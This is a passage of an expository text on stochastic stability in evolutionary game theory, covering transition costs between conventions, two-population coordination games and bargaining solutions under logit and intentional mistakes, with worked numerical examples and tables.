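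In a triangle with Windows at the top, OSX at the bottom left and Linux at the bottom right, three borders run from the interior equilibrium, one to each edge, and divide the triangle into basins of attraction. The direct route from Windows to Linux goes down the right-hand edge until it meets the Linux basin, 64% of the way along. The second, indirect route starts down the left-hand edge towards OSX. At 47% of the way along, it reaches the mixed equilibrium of Windows and OSX, then turns inward and follows the border between their basins to the interior equilibrium, where all three basins meet. From there, best replies can take the population to Linux at no cost.

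The first leg is the usual escape from Windows to OSX, with a cost of 1.63. At the end of it, Windows and OSX both have a payoff of 3.80 and Linux has a payoff of −0.07, so a switch to Linux has a cost of 3.87. On the second leg, two Windows users switch to Linux for every OSX user who does. This keeps the payoffs to Windows and OSX equal while the payoff to Linux rises, and all three are equal when 37% of the population uses Linux. The second leg therefore has a cost of ½ × 0.374 × 3.87 = 0.72, and the whole route has a cost of 2.36, compared with 2.89 for the direct one. With 100 agents and β = 1, this makes the indirect route roughly 10²³ times as likely.

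The table shows how the cost changes if some agents first switch from Windows to OSX and all later switches are to Linux.

| Share switching to OSX first | Cost of switches to OSX | Cost of switches to Linux | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.75 |
| 34% | 1.52 | 0.98 | 2.50 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 47% | 1.63 | 0.72 | 2.36 |

OSX users help move the population from Windows to Linux because Linux users gain from meeting them, while Windows users lose. The first person to try Linux in a Windows population gives up a payoff of 9, more than twice what they would give up at the mixed equilibrium.

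The best route also depends on where the population starts. The working paper gives the optimal direction from every state, and it divides the Windows basin into two parts along a straight line from the interior equilibrium to the edge of the triangle. In this example, the line meets the Windows–Linux edge where about 21% of agents use Linux. If more agents than that already use Linux and the rest use Windows, the best route is to continue directly to Linux.

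The indirect route also has a lower cost than the route that stops at the OSX convention, which totals 1.63 + 1.38 = 3.02. However, a population that reaches the mixed equilibrium can enter the OSX basin at zero cost, whereas staying on the border takes further mistakes. Most Windows populations that end up at Linux will therefore settle on OSX first and remain there until another run of mistakes. The transition cost alone does not give the expected time to reach a convention, which, as Sandholm and Staudigl point out, can depend on the chance of getting stuck at a third convention.

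### Indirect routes and the stable convention

In the operating systems game, the indirect route is cheaper for all three transitions that go against the cheaper round trip. (The totals come from unrounded figures.)

| Transition | Direct cost | First leg | Second leg | Transition cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows to Linux | 2.89 | 1.63 | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| OSX to Windows | 2.13 | 1.38 | 0.48 | 1.87 |
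| Linux to OSX | 1.88 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.54 |

The stable convention is still Windows. Indirect routes never change the stable convention in the class of games that Sandholm and Staudigl solve, because any tree that contains an indirect route can be replaced by a tree of direct arrows with no higher cost.

Three trees contain the arrow from Windows to Linux. In two of them, the OSX convention does not lead to Windows, so we can point the Windows arrow at OSX instead and avoid the cost of the second leg. The third tree runs from OSX to Windows to Linux. We can replace it with the tree from Windows to OSX to Linux, which here lowers the cost from 4.22 to 3.02. This replacement works in general because the direct move from OSX to Linux is the lowest-cost move available. It therefore costs no more than going from OSX to the mixed equilibrium with Windows and then along the border. If the move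 from OSX to Windows is indirect, its first leg alone costs as much as the direct move from OSX to Linux.

So for three strategies, the tree calculation with direct costs always identifies the stable convention, even where it overstates the cost of particular transitions. It therefore also works for games like the one at the start of this section when they have no potential function.

It matters for an example in Sandholm and Staudigl's paper. They start from the game in which the three conventions have payoffs 7, 6 and 5, and reduce strategy 2's payoff against strategy 1 by the skew q, which lies between 0 and 5. They state that direct paths are optimal for every such q. By their own formula, however, the route from convention 1 to convention 2 through the mixed equilibrium of 1 and 3 has a lower cost than the direct path once q exceeds about 2.04. At q = 4 its cost is 2.21, compared with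 2.70 for the direct path. Their conclusions about which convention is stable are still correct, because the minimum-cost trees do not need the indirect route.

### The same result by rearranging mistakes

Hwang and Rey-Bellet obtain these transition costs without control theory, by rearranging the switches on a path from convention 1 to convention 3 as they do for escapes.

Inside the basin of convention 1, repeated swaps again produce a path on which every switch is away from strategy 1. This can fail on the border with the basin of convention 2, because moving a switch forward may push the population into that basin.

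Hwang and Rey-Bellet treat the border separately. If a path leaves the border for the interior of the basin and later returns, someone must first give up a strategy other than 1, and someone must later give up strategy 1. Reversing the order of these two switches lowers the cost, so a minimum-cost path that has reached the border and still has to gain 3-players stays next to it. The same reasoning applies on the other side of the border, in the basin of convention 2.

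The remaining paths consist of switches away from strategy 1 until they reach the border, which they then follow. The skew determines the order of the mistakes before that point, and in the operating systems game the switches to OSX come first. In the limit of a large population, only the two routes in the formula for C_ik are left.

The derivation that rearranges switches always produces a path that real agents could follow, and most of its argument holds for a finite population. The control approach gives the optimal continuation from every state, and Sandholm and Staudigl expect it to extend to other choice rules. Under the probit rule, for example, V should be piecewise cubic instead of piecewise quadratic.

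### More than three strategies

Neither method yet gives transition costs for coordination games in general. Sandholm and Staudigl's method allows paths to leave the triangle, but their solution is valid because the best paths stay inside it. With four or more strategies, the best path may require agents to abandon a strategy that nobody plays. Its cost would then be only a lower bound on the true transition cost. A solution would need a verification theorem for paths restricted to the simplex. Sandholm and Staudigl see no conceptual difficulty in proving one but leave it for future work.

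Hwang and Rey-Bellet's paths never leave the simplex, but transitions are still harder to analyze than escapes because a transition may involve several basins, while an escape involves only one. With four strategies, the simplex is a tetrahedron and the borders between basins are surfaces. A path could follow the surface on which two strategies tie, then a line on which three tie, and then either enter the target basin or continue to the point where all four tie. Hwang and Rey-Bellet restrict their derivation to three strategies because of this geometry, although they believe a suitable extension would work.

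For larger games, the radius is still a lower bound on the cost of a transition, and the direct cost is still an upper bound. When the game has a potential, the drop in potential to the lowest-cost point of entry into the target basin is another lower bound. Exact results exist for some special classes of games. Hwang and Newton, for instance, study two-population games with any number of strategies in which players who fail to coordinate get nothing.

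### Bilingual games

Arigapudi's bilingual games have also been solved, but they have three strategies and only two conventions. The bilingual option is useful only while the population is divided. If everyone were bilingual, each agent could avoid the extra cost by using just one language. The results for coordination games therefore do not apply to these games.

A version of the Stag Hunt illustrates why such an option can change the long-run outcome. Suppose hunters can prepare for both kinds of hunt, which lowers their payoff by c. Hunters who prepare for both hunt hare with hare hunters and stag with everyone else.

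| Payoff of preparing for | against stag | against hare | against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 − c | 2 − c | 3 − c |

Every payoff difference in this game depends only on the share h of hare hunters, which makes the lowest-cost paths easy to find. At the hare convention, an agent who prepares for both gives up only c, while one who prepares only for stag gives up 2. The disadvantage of preparing for both is h + c − 1, so it disappears once a share c of the population has switched, at a total cost of ½c². The remaining hare hunters then do best by preparing for both as well. Once h falls below c/2, too few hare hunters remain to justify preparing for hare as well as stag, and everyone can move to stag through best replies.

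The way back is harder than in the original game. Hare becomes the best reply only when its share reaches 1 − c, instead of one third. As the share rises, the best reply changes from stag to both, and adding up the payoffs given up on the way yields a cost of ½ − c + ¾c². (Both formulas hold for c below 2/3.)

With c = 0.3, the cost of leaving the hare convention is 0.045 and the cost of leaving the stag convention is 0.27. Without the option to prepare for both, these costs are 0.67 and 0.17, respectively. Adding the option therefore changes the selected convention from hare to stag, the efficient one. With the option, stag is stable whenever c is less than 2 − √2 (about 0.59).

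## Two populations with different payoffs

In the games so far, all agents belong to one population and have the same payoffs. Many coordination problems involve two roles, such as buyers and sellers or employers and workers, and people in different roles may prefer different conventions.

Suppose suppliers and manufacturers each use one of two technical standards. When a supplier and a manufacturer with different standards meet, neither gets anything. The table gives the supplier's payoff followed by the manufacturer's.

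| | Manufacturer uses standard 1 | Manufacturer uses standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier uses standard 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier uses standard 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppliers prefer convention 1 and manufacturers prefer convention 2. Each side has n agents, and in each period one randomly drawn agent revises by the logit rule. Suppliers meet only manufacturers, so a supplier's payoff depends on the share of manufacturers using each standard, not on what other suppliers do. The same holds for manufacturers, with the roles reversed.

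Let A_ij and B_ij be the payoffs of the supplier and the manufacturer when the supplier plays i and the manufacturer plays j. At convention i, a supplier who switches to j loses L_ij = A_ii − A_ji, and a manufacturer who switches to j loses M_ij = B_ii − B_ij. In the example, the losses at convention 1 are 4 for suppliers and 1 for manufacturers. At convention 2, they are 1 for suppliers and 2 for manufacturers.

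### The two-population exit theorem

Hwang and Rey-Bellet extend their exit theorem to such games, with any number of strategies. They replace the marginal bandwagon property with a weaker condition:

A_ii − A_ji ≥ A_ik − A_jk and B_ii − B_ij ≥ B_ki − B_kj for all distinct i, j and k.

The condition applies to each population separately and allows equality, so it covers some bargaining games that fail the strict version. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also assume that, for every subset of strategies, each population has exactly one mixture of those strategies that makes the other population indifferent among them. They further assume that the two populations rank the conventions in opposite orders.

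Under these assumptions, the radius of convention i in a large population is the smallest of the direct costs R_ij, where

R_ij = min{ L_ij × M_ij/(M_ij + M_ji), M_ij × L_ij/(L_ij + L_ji) }.

The two expressions in the brackets are the costs of escapes driven by suppliers and by manufacturers. In the lowest-cost escape, only one population makes mistakes, and its members all make the same one. The cost of each mistake is the payoff lost by the member who makes it, while the number of mistakes needed depends on the other population's payoffs. If suppliers err, for example, manufacturers want to switch once a share M_ij/(M_ij + M_ji) of suppliers has switched. R_ij is the cost per member of one population, so the total cost is nR_ij.

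In one population, each deviation reduces the payoff loss from the next one, which is why the earlier formula has a factor of ½. With two populations, a manufacturer's loss depends only on the suppliers, who have not changed strategy. The last manufacturer to deviate therefore loses as much as the first, and the total loss is the area of a rectangle instead of a triangle.

Suppose that both sides have the same payoffs, so that M_ij = L_ij. Splitting a single population of 100 into two groups of 50 halves the number of agents who must err to escape a convention but doubles their average loss. The total loss is unchanged, so the convention is as durable as before.

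### Two strategies and the product of losses

The table applies the formula to the two standards.

| Escape | Who errs | Loss per mistake | Share who must err | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Suppliers | 4 | 33.3% | 1.33 |
| 1 to 2 | Manufacturers | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 to 1 | Suppliers | 1 | 66.7% | 0.67 |
| 2 to 1 | Manufacturers | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |

The direct costs are 0.8 for leaving convention 1 and 0.4 for leaving convention 2, so convention 1 is stochastically stable. Manufacturers drive both escapes, even though they prefer convention 2.

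Both expressions in the formula have the same numerator, which allows us to write it as

R_ij = L_ij × M_ij / max{L_ij + L_ji, M_ij + M_ji}.

The denominator is the same for escapes from i to j and from j to i. With two strategies, the stable convention is therefore the one with the larger product of losses, here 4 × 1 against 1 × 2. Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by the same comparison when the two players have different payoffs.

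The formula leaves out escapes in which both sides err, which involve a larger total loss of payoff. Suppose that a share p of suppliers and a share q of manufacturers have already left convention 1. The next supplier to err gives up 4 − 5q, and the next manufacturer gives up 1 − 3p. Each manufacturer's mistake therefore reduces the loss from a supplier's later mistake by 5/n, while each supplier's mistake reduces the loss from a manufacturer's later mistake by only 3/n. If both sides err, the total loss is smaller when manufacturers err first.

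Suppose they do, and that suppliers then err until manufacturers are willing to switch, which takes a third of the suppliers. The cost is

q + ⅓(4 − 5q) = 4/3 − ⅔q.

This total falls linearly from 1.33 when no manufacturers err to 0.8 when 80% of them do. At 80%, suppliers are indifferent between the standards, so their switches add nothing to the total. The total is higher for any escape in which fewer manufacturers err and supplier errors complete the transition.

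The numbers 5 and 3 in this argument are the sums of losses L_12 + L_21 and M_12 + M_21. If they were equal, the order of mistakes would not matter and the game would have a potential function. A two-strategy game with two populations has a potential function only in this case, whereas a two-strategy game with one population always has one.

Uniform mistakes also select convention 1, but by a different route. The easiest way to upset convention 1 is for a third of suppliers to err, whereas a fifth of manufacturers can upset convention 2. When the two populations are the same size, the two rules always agree. Under either rule, convention 1 is then stochastically stable if the share of manufacturers needed to upset it and the share of suppliers needed to upset it add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 113%.

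### Staudigl's analysis

Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, had already solved the two-strategy case for a broad class of noisy best-response rules that includes logit, probit and uniform mistakes. His model allows the two populations to differ in size. As in his later work with Sandholm, he treats the search for the minimum-cost path as an optimal control problem, but here he solves it with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that an optimal path must satisfy.

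The states form a square, with the share of suppliers on standard 2 along one side and the share of manufacturers on standard 2 along the other. The conventions occupy opposite corners. Each is surrounded by a rectangle of states in which its standard is the best reply for both populations. In the other two corners, the populations have different best replies, and where play goes next depends on who revises. If suppliers get the next opportunities, they may follow the manufacturers to the new standard, and if manufacturers get them, they may return to the old one. In both cases the revisers are playing best replies, so an escape requires suboptimal choices only until play leaves the rectangle.

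Staudigl finds that under the logit rule, this path runs straight along an edge of the square, and its cost is proportional to the area of the rectangle. The rectangle covers 4/15 of the square for convention 1 and 2/15 for convention 2. Multiplying these areas by 3, the smaller sum of losses, gives the costs of 0.8 and 0.4. In large populations, a convention is uniquely stable under the logit rule if and only if it is risk-dominant.

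He also identifies cases in which the stable convention need not be the risk-dominant one. One is a game with a single agent in each role. If either agent errs, the other's best reply is to follow, so the escape cost is the smaller of the two losses. Both conventions in the standards game then have an escape cost of 1, and both are stable. If suppliers got 1.5 instead of 1 from coordinating on standard 2, only convention 2 would be stable, although convention 1 would still have the larger product of losses, 4 against 3. With ten agents in each role, the logit rule would select convention 1 again. According to Staudigl, a convention cannot undergo this reversal if its strategy is the best reply for both players against an opponent equally likely to choose either strategy. The same holds if the convention is risk-dominant and the two sums of losses are equal.

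Under the probit rule, the link can fail even in large populations. The cost of a mistake is then proportional to the square of the loss, which favors many small losses over a few large ones. The lowest-cost path typically begins with mistakes by one population, then turns into the interior of the square, where members of both populations err in a fixed ratio until play reaches the mixed equilibrium. In the modified game, with the cost of a mistake equal to half the squared loss, the cost of leaving convention 1 is 0.35 and the cost of leaving convention 2 is 0.41, so convention 2 is stable. Under the logit rule, the costs are 0.73 and 0.55, so convention 1 is stable. Staudigl shows that, for populations of equal size, the probit rule also selects the risk-dominant convention if the sums of losses are equal, but that the two rules disagree in a large set of games if the sums differ.

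Attitudes to risk can also make costs nonlinear. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* models agents who evaluate an uncertain payoff by (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × payoff)], where θ is positive for risk-seeking agents and negative for risk-averse ones. The two populations may have different values of θ. A convention's lead is then generally not linear in the other population's shares, and it is not known in general which convention the logit rule selects. The paper shows that a convention is stable for all values of θ if, for each side, it is at least as good as its rival in both the payoff from coordinating and the worst payoff its strategy can yield, and strictly better in at least one of them. This result does not apply when the two sides disagree about which convention is better, as suppliers and manufacturers do.

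### Populations of different sizes

Staudigl's result for the logit rule also holds when one population is larger than the other. Suppose there are 100 suppliers and 300 manufacturers. The total cost of escaping convention 1 is 240 if manufacturers err and 133 if suppliers do. For convention 2, the costs are 120 and 67. Both escapes now have a lower cost when suppliers err, but the cost is still twice as high for convention 1. Population sizes affect who errs, but they scale both escape costs by the same factor, so they cannot change which convention is stable.

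Uniform mistakes do not have this property. Upsetting convention 1 takes about 33 mistakes, a third of the 100 suppliers. Upsetting convention 2 takes 60 mistakes, 20% of the 300 manufacturers, since doing so through the suppliers would take 67. Convention 2 is therefore stable, even though convention 1 is risk-dominant and was stable when the populations were equal. Staudigl proves that uniform mistakes select the risk-dominant convention in equal populations and notes that this equivalence fails when the sizes differ.

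Population size can matter under the logit rule too if agents do not err in every direction. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) study populations of different sizes whose deviations are partly intentional, meaning that people tend to deviate toward conventions that would benefit them. They find that a sufficiently large subordinate class can make a risk-dominated convention stable if deviations are intentional enough.

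The standards game shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 150 suppliers and 100 manufacturers, and that people err only toward the convention they prefer. Then only manufacturers can upset convention 1, at a logit cost of 80, and only suppliers can upset convention 2, at a logit cost of 100. Convention 2 is harder to leave, so it is stable, even though the smaller group prefers it. With 100 suppliers, the logit cost of leaving convention 2 would be only 67, and convention 1 would be stable. A larger group finds it harder to overturn a convention it dislikes because the same share of its members is more people.

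### More than two strategies

Before the general theorem was proved, Hwang and Newton (2016) studied two-population games with any number of strategies in which players get nothing unless they coordinate. Their paper, *Payoff Dependent Dynamics and Coordination Games*, covers a family of rules, including logit, under which the probability of a mistake depends log-linearly on payoffs. They show that one can closely approximate the difficulty of leaving a convention by considering only paths on which members of one population repeat a single mistake. Hwang, Lim and colleagues later used this approximation to study bargaining in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*.

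Hwang and Newton construct a function that bounds the cost of escape from below. If a direct path comes close to this bound, no other path can cost much less. The construction requires that players receive nothing when they fail to coordinate, and that the cost is linear in each population's state when the other's is fixed. Linearity helps because a linear function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends. In the calculation with 4/3 − ⅔q, the ends are paths on which only one side errs.

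Hwang and Rey-Bellet point out that the bound is not the cost of any actual path, so it offers little guidance on how to construct a similar bound for games with other payoffs. The method also does not apply to a single population, where the cost of a path is quadratic in the state. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's own proof rearranges actual paths and needs only the bandwagon condition, whereas Hwang and Newton's needs some payoffs to be zero.

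Hwang and Newton obtain results for both finite and infinite populations. They show that the approximation is not exact in a finite population, using an example in which the most likely escape involves two kinds of mistake.

The original standards game behaves the same way with nine agents on each side. If only manufacturers err, upsetting convention 1 takes eight mistakes, because 80% of nine is 7.2. Each mistake gives up a payoff of 1, for a total loss of 8. But after seven mistakes, a supplier who switches gives up only 4 − 5 × 7/9 = 0.11. If three suppliers then err, they lose 0.33 in total and their mistakes make manufacturers indifferent between the standards, so play can reach convention 2 with no further loss. The total loss on this mixed path is 7.33. It is lower because seven mistakes fall only 0.2 short of the threshold, so three suppliers' small losses can replace the eighth manufacturer's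 loss of 1.

Such combinations always reduce the cost only slightly. Suppose each agent in an escape path for n agents on each side is replaced with k copies that switch one after another. Their switches do not affect payoffs on their own side, so each copy incurs the same cost as the original agent, and the cost per agent does not change. A finite population therefore cannot have a lower escape cost per agent than the large-population limit. Repeating one mistake costs more than this limit only because the number of mistakes must be rounded up, which adds less than the loss from one mistake. The minimum total cost of escaping convention i is therefore between nr_i and nr_i plus one such loss, where r_i is the radius. In the example, nr_i is 7.2.

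With more than two conventions, the product of losses no longer identifies the stable one. Suppose there are three standards, and agents again get nothing unless their standards match.

| Convention | Supplier's payoff | Manufacturer's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

An agent who deviates from a convention loses her entire payoff whichever standard she tries, so each convention's product of payoffs is also its product of losses. Convention 2 has the largest product, so it risk-dominates both others. Without standard 3, convention 2 would be stochastically stable, since the transition from it to convention 1 has a resistance of 2.5 and the reverse transition has a resistance of 2.25.

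Standard 3 reverses the outcome. Suppliers like it best, so fewer manufacturers have to adopt it before suppliers switch. The cost of leaving convention 1 therefore falls to 2, and the cost of leaving convention 2 falls to 1.82. From convention 3, moving to convention 1 costs 0.67 and moving to convention 2 costs 0.55. The lowest-cost tree rooted at convention 1 runs from 2 to 3 to 1 and costs 2.48 when every arrow has its direct cost. The radii imply that a tree rooted at convention 2 costs at least 2.55 and a tree rooted at convention 3 at least 3.82. Convention 1 is therefore stable. Convention 3 changes the result even though the population spends almost no time there.

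## Bargaining under the logit rule

Bargaining is the main application of the two-population results to games with many strategies. Suppose each tenant farmer has to agree with the landlord she meets on how to share the harvest. Any division can become a convention, and the two sides rank the conventions in opposite orders. Hwang and Rey-Bellet cite a study by Young and Burke, which found that custom strongly influences the terms of crop-sharing contracts in Illinois.

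### Two games and three solutions

If a tenant's payoff is x, the most her landlord can get is y = f(x). The curve f is called the bargaining frontier. It slopes downward and is concave, so each further gain for the tenant reduces the landlord's payoff by more than the last. The possible values of x lie on a grid with steps of δ, and each strategy corresponds to one division on the grid.

In the Nash demand game, a tenant who names x demands x for herself, and a landlord who names x′ demands f(x′), which leaves x′ for the tenant. If x is at most x′, the demands are compatible and both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. In the contract game, both get nothing unless they name the same division. So if the tenant asks for less than the landlord would have left her, she gets her demand in the demand game but nothing in the contract game.

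Bargaining theory has three standard answers to the question of how to divide the harvest:

- The Nash solution maximizes the product x × f(x), which requires f/x = −f′.
- The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same payoff, so f(x) = x.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get under any agreement.

Theorists originally derived these solutions from properties that a good division should have. In the evolutionary approach, they start from a rule for how people choose and work out which division lasts.

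### One step up or down the frontier

Suppose tenants get x at the current convention. The population can move to x + δ or x − δ, and mistakes by either side can cause either move.

Tenants can cause a move up from x by demanding x + δ. Every landlord initially leaves only x, so a tenant who does this gets nothing instead of x. A landlord who demands f(x) now gets it only from tenants who still demand x, but he could get f(x + δ) from all tenants. He lowers his demand to f(x + δ) once the share of tenants demanding x + δ reaches [f(x) − f(x + δ)]/f(x), which is small on a fine grid.

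Landlords can cause the same move by demanding too little, and each one who does loses only f(x) − f(x + δ). But a tenant who raises her demand gets nothing from landlords who have not lowered theirs, so nearly all landlords must make this mistake before she does better by demanding more.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet derive the costs of all four possibilities in their appendix. The last column gives the limit of each cost divided by δ as δ goes to zero.

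| Move | Who errs, and how | Loss per mistake | Share who must err | Cost per unit of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Tenants demand more | x | [f(x) − f(x + δ)]/f(x) | −f′ × x/f |
| Up | Landlords demand less | f(x) − f(x + δ) | x/(x + δ) | −f′ |
| Down | Landlords demand more | f(x) | δ/x | f/x |
| Down | Tenants demand less | δ | f(x)/f(x − δ) | 1 |

Moves of more than one step cost more, so these four determine the radius. If tenants get more than landlords, landlords' mistakes are the cheaper way to move in both directions, at costs of −f′ and f/x. If tenants get less, their own mistakes are cheaper in both directions, at costs of −f′ × x/f and 1. In both cases,

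cost of moving up / cost of moving down = −f′ × x/f.

This ratio rises with x because the frontier is concave. Where it is below 1, the cheapest way to leave a convention is to move up, and where it is above 1, the cheapest way is to move down. The lowest-cost arrows therefore lead from both ends of the frontier to the point where the ratio is 1, and they form a single loop there. The radius is also largest there, so by the naive minimization test the stable convention lies at or next to this point. A ratio of 1 means that f/x = −f′. As the grid becomes finer, the standard logit rule therefore selects the Nash solution. (Mistakes vanish first, then the population grows, and only then does δ shrink.)

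On the frontier x²/4 + y² = 1, tenants can get at most 2 and landlords at most 1. Since −f′ = x/(4y), the Nash condition becomes x² = 4y², which gives tenants 1.41 and landlords 0.71. With steps of 0.02, tenants can move this convention up if 1.4% of them demand more. Each of those tenants loses 1.41, an average loss of 0.020 across all tenants. Landlords can also move it up if 98.6% of them demand less. Each of those landlords loses 0.010, an average loss of 0.010 across all landlords. The second way takes about 70 times as many mistakes but is far more likely in a large population with a high β.

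Uniform mistakes also select the Nash solution in this game, as Young showed in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). The reason differs because only the number of mistakes matters. Demanding too little is then irrelevant because it takes too many mistakes to upset a convention. In the example, even if landlords offered tenants almost everything, about 71% of them would have to err to upset the Nash convention. Upsetting a convention by demanding more takes a share of about −f′ × δ/f of tenants or δ/x of landlords, and these shares are equal at the Nash solution.

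Young's result still holds under some changes in how agents reason. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some agents predict the other side's best reply and play their own best reply to it. This can give them an advantage, but the Nash solution remains the unique long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

### Intentional mistakes

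At the Nash convention in the example, landlords are the poorer side, yet the most likely way for the tenants' share to rise is for landlords to demand too little. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, find this implausible because, they argue, people in economic conflicts do not accidentally experiment with contracts that would make them worse off if everyone adopted them. People might instead refuse a contract that gives most of the surplus to the other side, as employers do when they lock out workers who demand too much. In an earlier working paper, Bowles and Naidu argue that this assumption also fits historical studies better, because it implies that the people who bring about a change are those who benefit from it.

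Mistakes are intentional if agents err only toward conventions they prefer to the one containing their current best reply. A tenant or landlord, for example, may demand too much but never too little. Under the intentional logit rule, agents choose among the strategies this restriction allows with the usual logit probabilities.

This removes two of the four possibilities in the table. The cost of moving up is now always −f′ × x/f, and the cost of moving down is always f/x. Setting them equal gives Hwang and Rey-Bellet's new condition,

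(f/x)² = −f′.

In the example, the condition becomes x³ = 4y³, so tenants get 1.24 and landlords 0.78. The egalitarian solution would give each side 0.89. The next table shows the costs per unit of δ at each of these conventions.

| Convention (tenant, landlord) | Up: tenants demand more | Up: landlords demand less | Down: landlords demand more | Down: tenants demand less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (0.89, 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
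| Intentional logit (1.24, 0.78) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Nash (1.41, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under the standard rule, landlords' mistakes in the two directions have equal costs at the Nash convention. If landlords no longer demand too little, the cost of moving up doubles from 0.50 to 1.00, because tenants, who have more to lose, have to bring about the change. The cost of moving down stays at 0.50. The population is then more likely to move toward a smaller share for tenants, until the two costs are equal at 0.63.

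When the Nash and egalitarian solutions differ, the intentional solution is always a compromise between them. Suppose the Nash solution favors tenants. At that solution, −f′ equals f/x, which is less than 1 and therefore greater than (f/x)², so moving down is easier than moving up. At the egalitarian solution, f/x is 1 but −f′ is still less than 1, so moving up is easier. The intentional solution must therefore lie between the two. If the Nash solution favors landlords, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

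The result requires that agents never make unintentional mistakes, or that such mistakes vanish at a faster exponential rate. Making them rarer by a fixed factor is not enough. If landlords demanded too little only a thousandth as often as the standard rule implies, the probability would still fall at the same exponential rate as β grows, so the Nash solution would still be stable. This matters because most mistakes in experiments, but not all, are intentional.

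### Comparing payoffs between people

Suppose we measure tenants' payoffs in units half as large, so that every x doubles. The possible divisions of the harvest stay the same, but f/x and −f′ are both halved at each one. The Nash condition therefore still holds at the same division, but the intentional condition no longer does, because (f/x)² falls to a quarter of its earlier value while −f′ falls only to half.

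The frontier in the example is a quarter circle with the tenants' payoffs doubled. On the original circle, every solution discussed so far gives both sides 0.71. After the doubling, the Nash solution is (1.41, 0.71), the same division in new units. But the intentional solution is (1.24, 0.78), or (0.62, 0.78) in the original units, so tenants get a smaller part of the harvest.

Doubling tenants' payoffs changes their behavior in the model because logit probabilities depend on β multiplied by the payoff. If β stays the same, tenants respond twice as strongly to a given loss, as they would if their β were doubled on the original circle. They then risk losing an agreement less often, which makes it harder for them to push the convention up.

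Using a common β therefore means assuming that losing one unit of payoff deters a tenant exactly as much as a landlord. Hwang and colleagues point out that this assumption makes payoffs comparable between people, because the logit rule translates losses into probabilities of mistakes, and probabilities have the same meaning for everyone. Researchers could in principle test the comparison by measuring how often each side errs at different losses. But it concerns only behavior and does not establish that a unit of payoff contributes equally to both sides' well-being.

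If payoffs are amounts of money, the assumption of a common β is questionable, because a poor tenant may respond more strongly than a rich landlord to losing the same sum. The model would then give the tenant a smaller share than it would with a common β, even though she needs the money more. The standard logit rule avoids this problem in the demand game. If the two sides' values of β grow in a fixed proportion, rescaling one side's payoffs makes the two values equal, and this rescaling does not affect the Nash solution.

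### The contract game

In the contract game, as in the standards games, an agent who errs loses her whole payoff, whatever her mistake. A tenant who asks for slightly too little therefore loses as much as one who asks for nothing. This changes which mistakes matter, because an agent loses no more by offering the other side the best possible deal than by making a small concession, and it takes fewer such offers to change the other side's best reply.

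Let a be the most that tenants can get and b the most that landlords can get. If mistakes can go in any direction, the easiest way for tenants to upset a convention is to offer landlords b. Landlords want to switch once a share f/(f + b) of tenants has done so. Landlords can also upset the convention by offering tenants a, which requires a share x/(x + a) of landlords. All landlords or all tenants may then move to the extreme division by best replies. The side that would get nothing there is indifferent among its strategies, so play can reach any other convention without further mistakes. The convention with the largest radius is therefore stable.

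Under uniform mistakes, the radius is the smaller of these two shares. The radius is largest when the shares are equal, which requires f/b = x/a. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Young obtained in *Conventional Contracts* (1998). Binmore and colleagues also obtained it for the contract game, and they obtained the Nash solution for the demand game.

Under intentional mistakes, nobody makes such generous offers. Tenants who err can only demand more, and landlords are most willing to accept the smallest increase. The share of tenants who must err for landlords to accept is f(x)/[f(x) + f(x + δ)], slightly more than half, and the corresponding share of landlords is x/[x + (x − δ)]. The first share is larger when landlords would lose a larger fraction of their payoff by giving way. The two shares are equal when both sides would lose the same fraction, which on a fine grid means −f′/f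 = 1/x, the Nash condition. Naidu and colleagues obtained this result for uniform intentional mistakes.

In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang and colleagues solve the contract game under the logit rule. With intentional mistakes, about half of one side must still err, but each tenant who errs loses x and each landlord who errs loses f(x). On a fine grid, the radius approaches the smaller of x/2 and f(x)/2. It is largest when both sides have the same payoff, so the egalitarian solution is stable. The poorer side loses less by demanding more, so raising its payoff makes the convention more durable. The derivation assumes equal population sizes but not a symmetric frontier.

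Without the restriction to intentional mistakes, the radius is

min{ x × f/(f + b), f × x/(x + a) }.

Hwang and colleagues call the division that maximizes it the Logit bargaining solution. The easiest escapes again tend to come from mistakes by the poorer side, but the best payoffs a and b now matter too. The solution can therefore depend on divisions that never become stable conventions.

The solution can even give a side less when its opportunities improve. Suppose that the frontier is a straight line and that each side can get at most 1. Each side then gets 0.50. If the maximum for tenants rises to 1.1, they could get more than before at every landlord payoff below 1, but the solution gives them only 0.47 and gives landlords 0.57. Landlords can now offer tenants up to 1.1 instead of 1, so fewer landlords have to err for tenants to leave an existing convention. This makes conventions that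 favor tenants easier to upset. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions never reduce a side's payoff when the frontier stretches in its favor.

An example from Naidu and colleagues shows how much the form of mistakes can matter. Three contracts give the two sides payoffs of (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). The table below gives the minimum cost of a tree rooted at each contract, calculated from the direct costs.

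| Contract | Uniform | Uniform, intentional | Logit | Logit, intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
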